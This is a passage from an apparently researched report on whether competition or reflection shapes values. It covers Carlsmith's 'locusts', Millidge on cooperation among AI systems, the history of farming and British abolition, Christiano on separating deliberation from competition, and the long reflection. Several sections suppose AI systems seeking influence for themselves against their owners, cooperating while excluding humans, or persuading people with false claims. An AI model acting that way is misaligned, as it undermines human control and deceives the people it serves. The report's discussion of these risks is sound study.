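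A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence will have the advantage in space, and infers that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The commenter's main reason for favouring defence is that an attacker has to send a large force a very long way, while whoever arrives first can defend itself with a small part of the local resources. But the commenter adds that the most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets because they can't dodge.

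The 20% estimate seems to cover mainly what locusts could take by force. But if locusts reach most stars first, easy defence protects them instead. The estimate is more plausible if other civilizations have a head start, or if burning a galaxy adds hardly any speed.

Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, would change the calculation. It would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If agents can trigger it, one with very few resources could destroy what everyone else has, unless others policed everywhere to prevent it. The commenter who favours defence thinks there is about a 40% chance that this is possible.

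### Scruples, dependants and haste

Carlsmith lists other handicaps that good values could face even against rivals less strange than locusts. Someone who refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer strategies to choose from than a rival willing to do all three. The most effective strategy might also be harmful in itself. If workers produce the most when exploited, a ruler who cares about them can copy that strategy only by causing the suffering she wants to prevent. People sometimes answer that liberal societies have outperformed tyrannies, but Carlsmith considers a century or so of evidence too little to rule out a more competitive system that nobody has tried.

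Good agents may also have to protect biological humans, who need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. A rival with no one to protect doesn't have this vulnerability. A rival that doesn't care what its successors value can save the time and resources needed to check them. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, whether or not they are better.

Finally, agents that don't stop to think can act sooner, even if they would regret the result on reflection. A comment on the talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, in which people who first want to work out what the probes should do might launch theirs last.

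When a questioner suggested that bad agents could have handicaps too, Carlsmith agreed that his method was a little unfair. He had been free to pick whichever rival would do best against good values, whereas a real rival might have scruples or dependants of its own. It would be surprising if no possible set of values had an advantage over good ones, but the most dangerous kinds of competitor may never arise in practice. The strategy-stealing assumption could therefore be false in general but hold well enough against the rivals that good agents meet.

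### Keeping locusts out of the race

If locusts would win, one remedy is to prevent anyone from creating them, or to stop them before they become powerful. Carlsmith also considers limits on colonization, reproduction, technology and military power. He finds such measures frightening even where they might be necessary, and compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He shares Bostrom's worries about oppression and stagnation, and adds that even a well-meaning enforcer might protect established groups from challenge.

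The limits might also fail. Selection would continue inside the controlled society, for example among its institutions and ideas. Like Hendrycks, Carlsmith expects competition to favour agents that want growth or power for its own sake, so locusts could emerge gradually without anyone designing them. A civilization that had given up competing would also be at a disadvantage if it met aliens who had not, as Hanson warned. Carlsmith accepts this, but he suspects life is too rare for any aliens to be close enough to meet.

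How much control is worth accepting depends partly on how bad a world of locusts would be. The most competitive locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any sophisticated mind that can examine itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Carlsmith treats their consciousness as an open question and is more doubtful that their world would contain pleasure, beauty or kindness to the weak.

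Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust" because it makes an enemy of anyone who cares somewhat more about growth than others do. In the interview, he hoped for bargains that would include such agents wherever possible. He also wants people's values to keep changing as they learn, so he is wary of shutting competition down completely. Overall, he still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

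The fact that competition produced humans does not reassure Carlsmith. He imagines a middle-sized fish that exists because of a process that creates ever bigger fish. The fish can be glad that the process got as far as middle-sized fish, and still have good reason to stop the process before a bigger fish eats it.

### Cooperation as a way to win

The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, he argued that competition created human kindness and fairness. Groups whose members helped one another outcompeted isolated individuals, so affection and friendship spread. Anger leads people to punish cheats who would otherwise live off others' efforts, and Millidge thinks envy is useful because it discourages large differences in power. Societies then turned these drives into ideals such as honour,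 justice and charity. If many AI systems compete, they might develop similar values for the same reasons.

Millidge also doubts that competition would leave only one kind of winner. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet they are extremely diverse. A species loses its advantage as it becomes common, because others specialize against it. Organisms also have limited energy, so they can't be the best at everything. This is good evidence that competition doesn't make everything uniform, but weaker evidence that it preserves what people value, because plankton are diverse without having love or poetry.

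Cooperative values evolve only in some circumstances. Millidge gives these conditions:

- Agents have roughly equal power, so a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can both gain from dealing with each other.
- Cheating is a real danger, and they have ways to prevent it.
- They meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved, or know them by reputation.
- They can communicate well.
- They can't calculate the best move every time, so they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

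The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model, shows why repeated dealings matter. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, cheating earns more points whatever the other player does. But suppose each round is followed by another with probability p, and each player stops cooperating for good once the other has cheated. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − p) points in total, while one who cheats from the start can expect 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is therefore at least as good if p ≥ 1/2.

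The same model shows why equal power matters. Suppose one player becomes so strong that it can take 4 points in every round, whatever the other does. It has no reason to settle for 3 by cooperating, however long the game lasts, because the weaker player can't threaten to lower its score.

### Which conditions might fail among AI systems

Equal power looks the most fragile. An AI system that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself, which can acquire still more chips, so an early lead might grow quickly. Millidge replies that being stronger than any single rival is far from being stronger than all of them together, which leaves room for coalitions. He therefore recommends giving as many AI systems as possible decent, overlapping values, so that they have reason to band together against the occasional paperclip maximizer.

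But AI systems could balance one another's power without including people, who might have little to offer them, as Hendrycks also argued. A commenter on Millidge's talk observes that human cooperation developed between individuals of similar power, and that the way humans have treated other animals is not encouraging. Millidge hopes that people will join the AI systems' society through technology that connects brains directly to computers. Such technology would help with communication but wouldn't by itself make people useful or powerful.

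However, reputation and communication might work better among AI systems than among humans. AI systems could keep permanent records, exchange internal states instead of sentences, and inspect one another's code for signs of deception. Millidge thinks they might cooperate far more than humans do.

Agents could cooperate better and still keep less of what people recognize as morality. Much of human morality exists to deter cheats, and agents that could read one another's minds would need it less. With enough computing power, a system could work out in each case whether betrayal would benefit it, instead of following a rule against betrayal. Systems might also merge instead of trading, or each have a single goal that leaves them little to trade.

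Another objection in the comments is that a clever AI system might cooperate only because it is useful. Evolution led humans to care about some friends for their own sake, rather than treating them well only while it is useful. An AI might get the same benefits without caring, since the advantages of cooperation are no harder to discover than quantum mechanics. Another commenter compares cooperative machines to corporations, which have useful reputations and contracts but which hardly anyone values for their own sake.

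Millidge largely accepted these points. He said that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always do so, and that cooperation among AI systems need not involve humans or the values that humans consider good. His account of the past is therefore compatible with Carlsmith's fears about the future, but they still disagree about how likely the favourable conditions are. In the experiments on language-model agents, selection increased cooperation among some models and reduced it among others, so the results don't give much support to either position.

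### Whether values and competition will come apart

If strategy-stealing works, values eventually stop affecting who wins. Every serious competitor will be clever and patient enough to use the best strategy, so they will all do equally well regardless of their values, and the values they hold at that point could last indefinitely. Otherwise, some values will keep giving their holders an advantage, and competition will keep changing which values are common.

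The main reason to expect values to keep changing is that agents have to produce successors, including improved versions of themselves. An agent that wants its successors to share its values must check every new design, and may have to reject a powerful one it can't understand well enough to trust. An agent that is content for its successors to have power, whatever their values, can skip these checks. Some countries took a similar risk when they founded colonies that later broke away and became very influential.

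A last invented example shows what this could select for. Careful and careless agents each start with half of all resources. The careful agents spend some resources on checks that ensure all their heirs share their values, so they grow by only 2.8% a year. The careless agents grow by 3.0%, but each year 0.5% of their resources goes to heirs who want something else. Their original values therefore grow by about 2.5% a year, more slowly than those of the careful agents. Yet if the new heirs are careless too, careless agents as a whole still grow by 3.0%, and after about 1,130 years the careful agents' share has fallen from half to a tenth. By then the careless agents share few values, though few of them object to this. The result would change if checks used no resources, or if enough of the new heirs became careful.

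Digital minds can copy themselves exactly, which might make checks very easy. A system might also store its goals in a separate component that it never alters while improving the rest of itself. But exact copying doesn't help with new designs, and the same stored goal might lead a different mind to behave differently. Current AI systems are also too messy to have a component that anyone could identify as their goals and leave unchanged.

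The pressure towards carelessness might ease with time. Designs are hardest to check when they are new, and haste helps most when there are unclaimed resources to grab. A civilization that had settled all the space it could reach and discovered most useful technologies would have fewer new designs and fewer unclaimed resources. A singleton could also stop its subjects from competing through reckless redesign, though it would have to control competition among its own parts.

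A commenter on Carlsmith's talk suggests that people disagree about strategy-stealing partly because they mean different things by "values". The word can refer to goals that have nothing to do with their holder's survival, such as making paperclips or maximizing everyone's happiness. Someone with such a goal can adopt almost any strategy in the meantime. But "values" can also refer to the ways a creature or culture keeps itself going, such as an animal's instincts or a people's traditions. These are already strategies, so anyone who replaces them with a rival's loses them. For example, people who value living honestly or slowly give that up for as long as they put it off to compete.

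If values and competition remain linked, it would be risky to let AI systems compete freely now and rely on them to serve human values later. Those values would have to survive a long series of redesigns, against rivals that devoted no resources to preserving theirs. A paperclip maximizer would also struggle to preserve its goal, so continued competition would make it less likely that the universe ends up permanently devoted to an arbitrary goal.

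Even if competition continued, the outcome would still depend on the starting point. Competitors mostly have to adapt to one another, so different populations can settle into different stable arrangements. Animals still carry peculiarities of ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since.

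## Whether selection or reflection changed values in the past

Millidge finds it encouraging that competition produced human kindness, but Carlsmith does not. Their disagreement is hard to settle partly because nobody knows how much past moral change came from competition and how much from reflection.

Values can change because selection alters the mix of people or because reflection changes people's minds, and over long stretches of history each process should leave other signs too. Values that spread by selection should follow what brings success in war, trade or population growth, and societies that make their living in the same way should have arrived at similar values independently. Values that changed through reflection should sometimes have changed in lasting ways that disadvantaged the people who held them. If an argument instead makes its listeners richer, the values it supports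 might spread through selection or reflection. But even a change that disadvantages people can be a fashion, and a law or a navy can keep a value in force long after people have stopped thinking about it.

### The spread of farming

The rise of farming is Assadi's main historical example of what he calls an evolutionary future, one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies supported more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. In a hypothetical valley that could feed either 50 foragers or 500 farmers, the farmers could be shorter and sicker and still take the land. After thousands of years of this, nearly everyone lived by farming.

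The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity. Stone Age people couldn't coordinate across continents, and he doubts that most of them would have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life even if they could have.

Assadi claims only that this is a plausible reading of the archaeological and genetic evidence. If it's right, a way of life can take over the world while making many of its followers worse off. This reading is less direct evidence about values. A family might have started planting crops because it had lost its hunting grounds, and its great-grandchildren might have been the first to admire obedience or inherited rank.

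### Morris on energy and values

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris divides history into three stages, in which people get their energy from foraging, farming or fossil fuels. He argues that each source of energy limits what kinds of society can succeed, and that each kind of society rewards particular values. Ranalli's summary of the book, *Fueling Value Change* (2016), describes a broad pattern in which people tolerate less violence as their societies capture more energy per person. Their tolerance of political, economic and gender hierarchy tends to rise with farming and fall again with fossil fuels.

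Morris's explanation is a form of selection. According to *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the Commonwealth Club's announcement of a talk by Morris, people in forager bands do better if they value equality but are ready to settle problems violently, while farming societies reward people who accept hierarchy. This makes some sense, since a band that carries everything it owns has little for a chief to control, while a farming state has stores to guard and canals to maintain.

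Hanson reviewed Morris's book in *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, on Overcoming Bias. He found enough detail in it to show that each of the three eras had typical environments and values. But he thought that Morris seldom explained why a specific feature of an environment should favour a specific value, and relied mainly on how consistently the eras differed. That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because farming societies often descended from one another or copied their neighbours, so a hundred of them with similar values provide far fewer than a hundred independent cases.

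Morris sums up his view in the phrase "each age gets the thought it needs". A reviewer of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* in *The Humanist* warned that this could be a tautology. If whatever people believe counts as what their age needed, no evidence could count against the theory. To test it, someone would have to predict which values an environment rewards before looking at the values people there hold.

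The book also includes replies by four other writers. The classicist Richard Seaford objects that Morris assumes that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change, and so makes the ideology of late capitalism look like a law of nature. Pitetti (2017) reports in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that Morris dismisses this charge. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard criticizes Morris's theory of values and distinguishes the values people hold from those worth holding. Even if Morris correctly explains why farmers accepted hierarchy, his explanation would not show that they were right to accept it.

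The economists Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested a much narrower match between environment and values in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than working with a hoe, so men did more of the field work where people used ploughs. They combined ethnographic records of traditional farming with modern data on employment and attitudes, and found that descendants of plough users have less equal views about gender. The women among them are also less likely to work outside the home, run firms or hold political office. These differences also appear among the children of immigrants to Europe and the United States, who face the same labour markets regardless of how their ancestors farmed.

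This is good evidence that ways of making a living can shape values, and that families pass those values on after the original reason has gone. It does not show whether societies with these norms outgrew others, or whether people came to approve of a division of labour they already practised.

### Why values changed after industrialization

Hanson accepts selection as an explanation for the values of foragers and farmers. Both were so poor that a small advantage could be enough for one group to replace another. Foraging lasted for thousands of generations and farming for hundreds, long enough for such replacements to accumulate. But industrial societies have existed for fewer than a dozen generations, and Hanson thinks selection among them has been weak, as he also argues in his work on cultural drift.

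He also cites the World Values Survey, which has tracked attitudes across many countries. Little of the growth in support for democracy and gender equality came from successful nations displacing others, or from successful people replacing others within a nation. Hanson says most of it came from people changing their own values, largely because they became richer. He suggests that human values have always depended on wealth, which would explain the return towards forager values that he counts as part of cultural drift.

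That would leave little for either selection or reflection to explain. A woman who comes to support gender equality as her country grows rich may have excellent reasons for it, but on Hanson's account she might not have found them convincing if she had stayed poor. It would help to know whether people's values revert when they become poor again, as they should if those values depended on wealth rather than on good arguments.

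Assadi also thinks selection is weak at present, and gives nuclear power as an example. Many countries restrict it more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and looser rules might make their economies more competitive. Strong selection would have worked against such a policy.

### What abolition cost Britain

The abolition of slavery is the most promising example of reflection changing values, because Britain seems to have acted against its own interest. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to free the slaves in most of the empire. For decades afterwards, the Royal Navy tried to stop other countries' slave ships.

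In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and because free-market ideas gained ground after American independence. According to Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, but the claim about free-market ideas has held up better.

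Much of the evidence on profits comes from the historian Seymour Drescher. According to The New York Review of Books, he used the same kind of trade statistics as Williams and showed that Britain's trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. That trade's share of British overseas trade did not begin a long decline until well after the 1807 ban. In the years before the ban, British ships carried about half of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar.

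The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated what Britain lost by giving all this up and pressing others to do the same. They put the economic cost at about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and the cost in British lives at about 5,000, mostly from disease. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in development aid without commercial strings between 1975 and 1996. These are the items in their estimate:

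| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slaveowners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal effort | 0.05% |

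The items add up to 1.95% rather than the published 1.78%, so some may overlap. Most of the total is lost business, which depends on a guess about how much Britain would have traded if it had kept slavery. But the direction of the effect is fairly clear. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled in the 35 years after the ban.

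Many Britons who supported abolition knew roughly what it would cost, so the damage to the country's interests was not simply a miscalculation. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million in compensation to slaveowners, about 5% of GDP, when the national debt was already more than twice GDP.

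The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied why Britain kept up the naval patrols, and Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes their results. The patrols took up more than 14% of the fleet at their peak around 1850. They captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the slave trade only modestly. Opponents tried several times to end the patrols, and Gwee and Tan's analysis of the votes in Parliament found that ideology was the main factor behind support for them. This is evidence against a purely economic explanation, but a vote doesn't show whether a member acquired his ideology by weighing arguments or by growing up in a family that held it.

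### From disapproval to action

Arguments against slavery were not enough on their own to produce action. Kaufmann and Pape say that most Britons had long thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, yet no significant constituency for action existed before the early 1780s. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, compares these Britons to the many people today who know that eating meat involves cruelty but carry on because everyone does it.

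Brown thinks the American Revolution helped turn disapproval of slavery into a movement. Americans blamed British merchants for slavery, the British blamed American planters, and a subject both had preferred to avoid became political. Campaigners then drew attention to the cruelty by circulating a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Thomas Clarkson, a leading campaigner, wrote that it seemed to horrify everyone who saw it. People who changed their conduct after seeing an accurate picture of what they were paying for were reflecting in the sense used in this report.

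Nearly all the campaigners also had other purposes. For the Quakers, giving up slaves began as a way of showing what it meant to be a Quaker. Clarkson was in his early twenties and wanted to make his name. Brown doesn't think this made them insincere, since people usually act from several motives.

Kaufmann and Pape emphasize religion and political luck. Most of the movement's core supporters were Protestants outside the established Church, who saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish England. The three largest of these sects made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s. They succeeded because they could sometimes tip the balance between the main parties. In 1807 the ruling elite hoped that banning the slave trade would improve its tarnished reputation, and in 1832 the sects and their allies gave the Whig party its decisive margin. Most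 of those who voted for abolition may therefore have changed their policy without changing their values much.

### Whether abolition had to happen

The philosopher William MacAskill concludes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was not inevitable. He considers whether machines would eventually have made slavery unprofitable, but notes that sugarcane and cotton were harvested by hand until well into the twentieth century, and that enslaved people had also worked as servants, craftsmen and even managers. Liberal ideas might eventually have ended slavery, but societies can live with moral inconsistencies for a long time. Nazi Germany brought back forced labour, using about 11 million labourers during the Second World War.

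MacAskill relies heavily on Brown, though Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses the unusual moment after Britain lost its American colonies, while MacAskill stresses the choices of the activists. Brown told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that they were not a natural part of modernization, and declines to call them unlikely. He accepts that nobody can prove such claims either way.

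Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral change for abolition when the credit belongs to revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. The uprising that began in Haiti in 1791 overthrew the then richest slave colony in the Americas. The people who fought in it didn't need to be persuaded that slavery was wrong. They won by force, so in that colony opposition to slavery prevailed through something closer to selection than to persuasion.

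The later spread of abolition also depended heavily on force. Brown believes that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts, including coercion of Brazil and Cuba, with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade. Opposition to slavery became common around the world partly because the most powerful state of the time happened to oppose slavery.

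A value can spread by selection even if it handicaps those who hold it, provided they are strong for other reasons. Opposing slavery made Britain poorer than it would otherwise have been, but the British had enough ships and money to impose their view anyway. This resembles genetic hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one. The pattern is mildly encouraging for people whose good values put them at a disadvantage, though a powerful state could spread bad values in the same way.

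### Who was in control

Reformers sometimes achieved their goals, but Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's paper, doubts that people have ever steered history as a whole. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, he questions the common worry that AI will make humanity "lose control" of its future. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace foraging, or that states, slavery and stricter hierarchies would follow, and nobody chose the transition to the modern world. He thinks no generation can choose the future while there is strong competition or a lot of random drift.

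Garfinkel also thinks that values have mostly followed technology and economics. For example, people did not first become less egalitarian and then take up farming as a result. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. One commenter responded with the example of vegetarianism, which has been much more common in India than in southern China for centuries despite similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that this was a good example and added that religious differences can last more than a thousand years. He still expects technology to matter more over longer periods, unless selection becomes much weaker.

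There are still reasons to worry about AI. As Garfinkel says, people might lose control over their own lives, which is different from failing to control the next thousand years. Another commenter suggests that humanity might also miss a rare chance to gain control it never had. But that control would be worth having only if the people who gained it chose something better than what would have happened anyway.

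### Why the record can't settle it

Farming spread across many regions over thousands of years, but abolition happened essentially once, in a wave that started in Britain. We therefore have no comparable case to show whether the arguments against slavery would have succeeded without the American Revolution, or whether slavery would have ended without those arguments.

The causes are also hard to separate. The Protestant sects that campaigned against slavery grew along with the urban middle class, which was growing because of economic change. Their members had reasons for opposing slavery, but those reasons became influential partly because the sects grew. A demanding moral cause may also help a group by giving its members a shared identity and showing who is committed, as it did for the Quakers. A movement of people who reflect carefully can still owe its success to such advantages. This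 wouldn't make their reasons worse, but it would mean that other groups with equally good reasons might have disappeared.

Historians know much less about moral movements that failed, which makes reflection look more successful than it was. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after French writers had argued against it for decades. Napoleon brought it back eight years later, and it lasted until 1848. If Britain had also restored slavery after abolishing it, slavery might now be a standard example of how little moral arguments achieve.

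## Whether reflection can be protected from competition

The campaign against slavery mixed argument with competition for votes, trade and reputation, which makes it hard to tell how much the arguments achieved. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Paul Christiano asks whether people could keep deliberation and competition apart in future. He uses "deliberation" to mean reflection in a broad sense, including learning about the world, talking to others and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars.

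Competition pushes people to get good at winning fights, delegate to whichever AI is available first, and adopt whichever ideologies spread best, whereas deliberation pushes them to become who they want to be and to delegate only to an AI whose judgement they trust. Christiano expects competition to accelerate over the next hundred years, especially once AI systems compete on people's behalf, and he fears that this could derail deliberation.

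### Competing through AI systems

Christiano imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who want different things and compete for influence. They could pause the competition until they had worked out what they wanted and settled their differences. Besides agreeing to a truce, they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Otherwise, Alice's economy could keep growing while Bob was thinking, and she would be stronger when the pause ended. Christiano doesn't dismiss this idea, but he considers it uncertain and distant enough that people probably need a stopgap.

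Alternatively, Alice and Bob could go on competing but try to keep the competition from affecting their conclusions. Without AI, they could compete now and think later, but by then years of competition would have changed them. With AI, each could hand the competition over to an AI system that makes money, fights wars and keeps its owner safe. Once Alice knew what she wanted, she would tell her system how to use the influence it had gained. This plan relies on something like the strategy-stealing assumption, since her system has to keep up with rivals whatever their values.

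For the plan to work, Alice's AI system has to compete well, protect her from the harmful effects of competition, and follow her instructions when she eventually gives them. A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from its owner's, would not follow those instructions. If the most competitive systems seek influence for themselves, Alice still has to use one to keep up with Bob, but she ends up competing with it too. In the worst case, the goals typical of the most capable AI systems would determine the future, and Alice's conclusions would have no effect.

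Even an obedient system might not keep competition out of Alice's thinking. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that if an AI does whatever its owner intends, rivals have a reason to change what she intends. In a strange enough situation, she might also have no clear intention for the system to follow. She would then have to work out what she wanted while competing, which the plan was supposed to avoid.

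The competition could also be over before Alice and Bob finish talking. At the start, neither knows who will become more powerful, so each has reason to promise to treat the other with respect. But they talk at a human pace while their systems compete at full speed, and once Alice has clearly won, she no longer needs Bob's promise. Christiano suggests they quickly make a minimal agreement, for example to avoid learning who won until they have agreed on more. He admits such ideas are "pretty weird". He had imagined people having ten years or more to deliberate, perhaps a generation, but said in the comments that even this might not be realistic.

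### Persuasion

Persuasion is hard to classify as either reflection or competition. If Bob explains why he cares about wilderness, Alice may learn something she would never have worked out alone. If he leaves out inconvenient facts and plays on her fears, he wins an ally through what looks like the same kind of conversation. Each also has a motive to become smarter quickly so they can manipulate the other, even if both would rather take their time.

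Alice could have her own AI screen what she reads. One participant in the discussion thinks recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one it predicts will work best, an equally capable defender can make the same prediction. Screening protects only people whose AIs are as capable as the attacker's, and those AIs still need a way to distinguish manipulation from a good reason to change one's mind.

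Christiano also suggests that Alice and Bob could think separately, perhaps for a very long time. They could not learn from each other while apart, and when they met again, each might wonder whether the other had become hostile. Or they could agree early to avoid certain kinds of manipulation. He expects all of this to be messy and doubts that anyone can completely separate deliberation from competition.

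AI systems can already out-argue skilled humans, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The table gives the average shift in points, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics:

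| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, canvassers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

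The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants' suspicion that someone had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05).

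This makes it less likely that listeners will screen out manipulation for themselves. But the result for the slower AI suggests that Alice and Bob could protect themselves somewhat by agreeing to talk at human speed. The effects also faded among people who answered again five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

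A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone's values permanently. The experiments concerned policies rather than basic values, and they don't show what happens to people who consult the same system every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that control such systems could gain influence by deciding which positions the systems argue for.

### Whether competition keeps reasoning honest

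Wei Dai raised a more basic doubt in his comments on Christiano's post. He suggested that deliberation may have worked as well as it has only because competition punished societies that reasoned badly. He traces current standards of reasoning to the European Enlightenment and says they spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, the standards might decay, with nothing to restore them.

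Dai suggests this could happen because people hold beliefs partly to show what kind of person they are, so standards of argument can drift like fashions. He adds that new technologies such as cable news and social media can disrupt good habits without anyone intending it. In the past, groups that happened to find effective standards could spread them by outcompeting others. Dai thought standards were already slipping in 2021. People in local policy debates were judging arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and several people close to him had become certain that Donald Trump's opponents had stolen an election.

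Christiano accepts part of this. His original post calls competition an important check on deliberation and says that getting rid of it is scary. Alice might never think seriously about what to do with her resources. Bob's community might reason so badly that it reaches insane conclusions, and a third person, Charlie, might eventually be careless enough to build a misaligned AI. Normally, all three would lose influence to more careful people. If a settlement guaranteed their shares of the future, they could keep those shares and waste them. Christiano would therefore like to preserve safer kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be the best place to live.

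Christiano and Dai disagree about how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose through bad deliberation. Dai expects the loss to be more than half. Christiano guesses that humanity will lose about 10% through easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and a further 10% through hard ones. He thinks competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. On his figures, competition would save about 5% of the potential value, so it would be worth keeping only if it did less damage than that in other ways. On Dai's estimate, the benefit could be much larger, though he doesn't say how much of the loss competition would prevent.

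Neither of them derived these numbers from data. Christiano sees little evidence that societies slide back permanently, and Dai admits that such evidence is hard to find because nobody can see the far future. But Dai asks why Christiano is so sure that almost everyone who adopts a bad idea will eventually give it up. Christiano worries most about lock-in, a state in which people can hardly change their values or institutions, if at all. For example, someone might hold a mistaken view for a few years and have an AI make it permanent. For this reason, he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. Despite his lower estimates, he considers bad deliberation about as important a problem as AI alignment, and guesses that it gets between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

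Dai's argument works better for beliefs about means than for beliefs about ends, because competition is a better check on the former. False beliefs about metallurgy give a country worse guns, which its rivals may exploit, but false beliefs about what is worth wanting may not weaken it. A country can even lose out by correcting such beliefs, as Britain did when it gave up the slave trade. Still, people use habits such as asking for evidence and listening to critics in both kinds of reasoning, so if these habits decayed, moral reasoning would probably suffer too.

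### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", which is similar to Christiano's pause but much larger in scale. Humanity would first make itself secure against extinction and similar catastrophes, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more. MacAskill has considered longer periods in interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), imagining ten billion people debating for 10,000 years in one and mentioning a million years in another.

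MacAskill's main reason is that even careful thinkers have made terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle, who was extremely intelligent and morally committed, defended slavery. A delay would also lose little of the future's value if civilization could last for billions of years. Christiano estimated in the comments on his post that each year's delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of that value, so 10,000 years would lose about 0.001%. MacAskill would not want people to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it, because that would close off their options. AI systems could instead supply arguments and new experiences and leave the judgements to people, at least at first.

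Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects that within a few decades ordinary choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a world government, which he also distrusts for other reasons. People might also come to see a static world of debate as ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group might be able to prolong it forever.

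In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of Hanson's post, one participant replied that society could change a great deal during the reflection as long as it ruled out steps that nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that if even very costly reversals count as possible, it's unclear that anything except total extinction is irreversible. This matters because the proposal needs a workable rule about what to forbid. Another participant doubted that people would accept such a rule where it hurt them. If scientists learned to stop ageing, for example, few people would agree to wait thousands of years to learn whether an ageless society was a good idea. Others thought that advanced AI would probably arrive long before the reflection could begin, so the reflection's conclusions might come too late to matter. A more hopeful participant suggested a shorter version,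 in which governments would hold back the most powerful AI for some decades until they reached a consensus.

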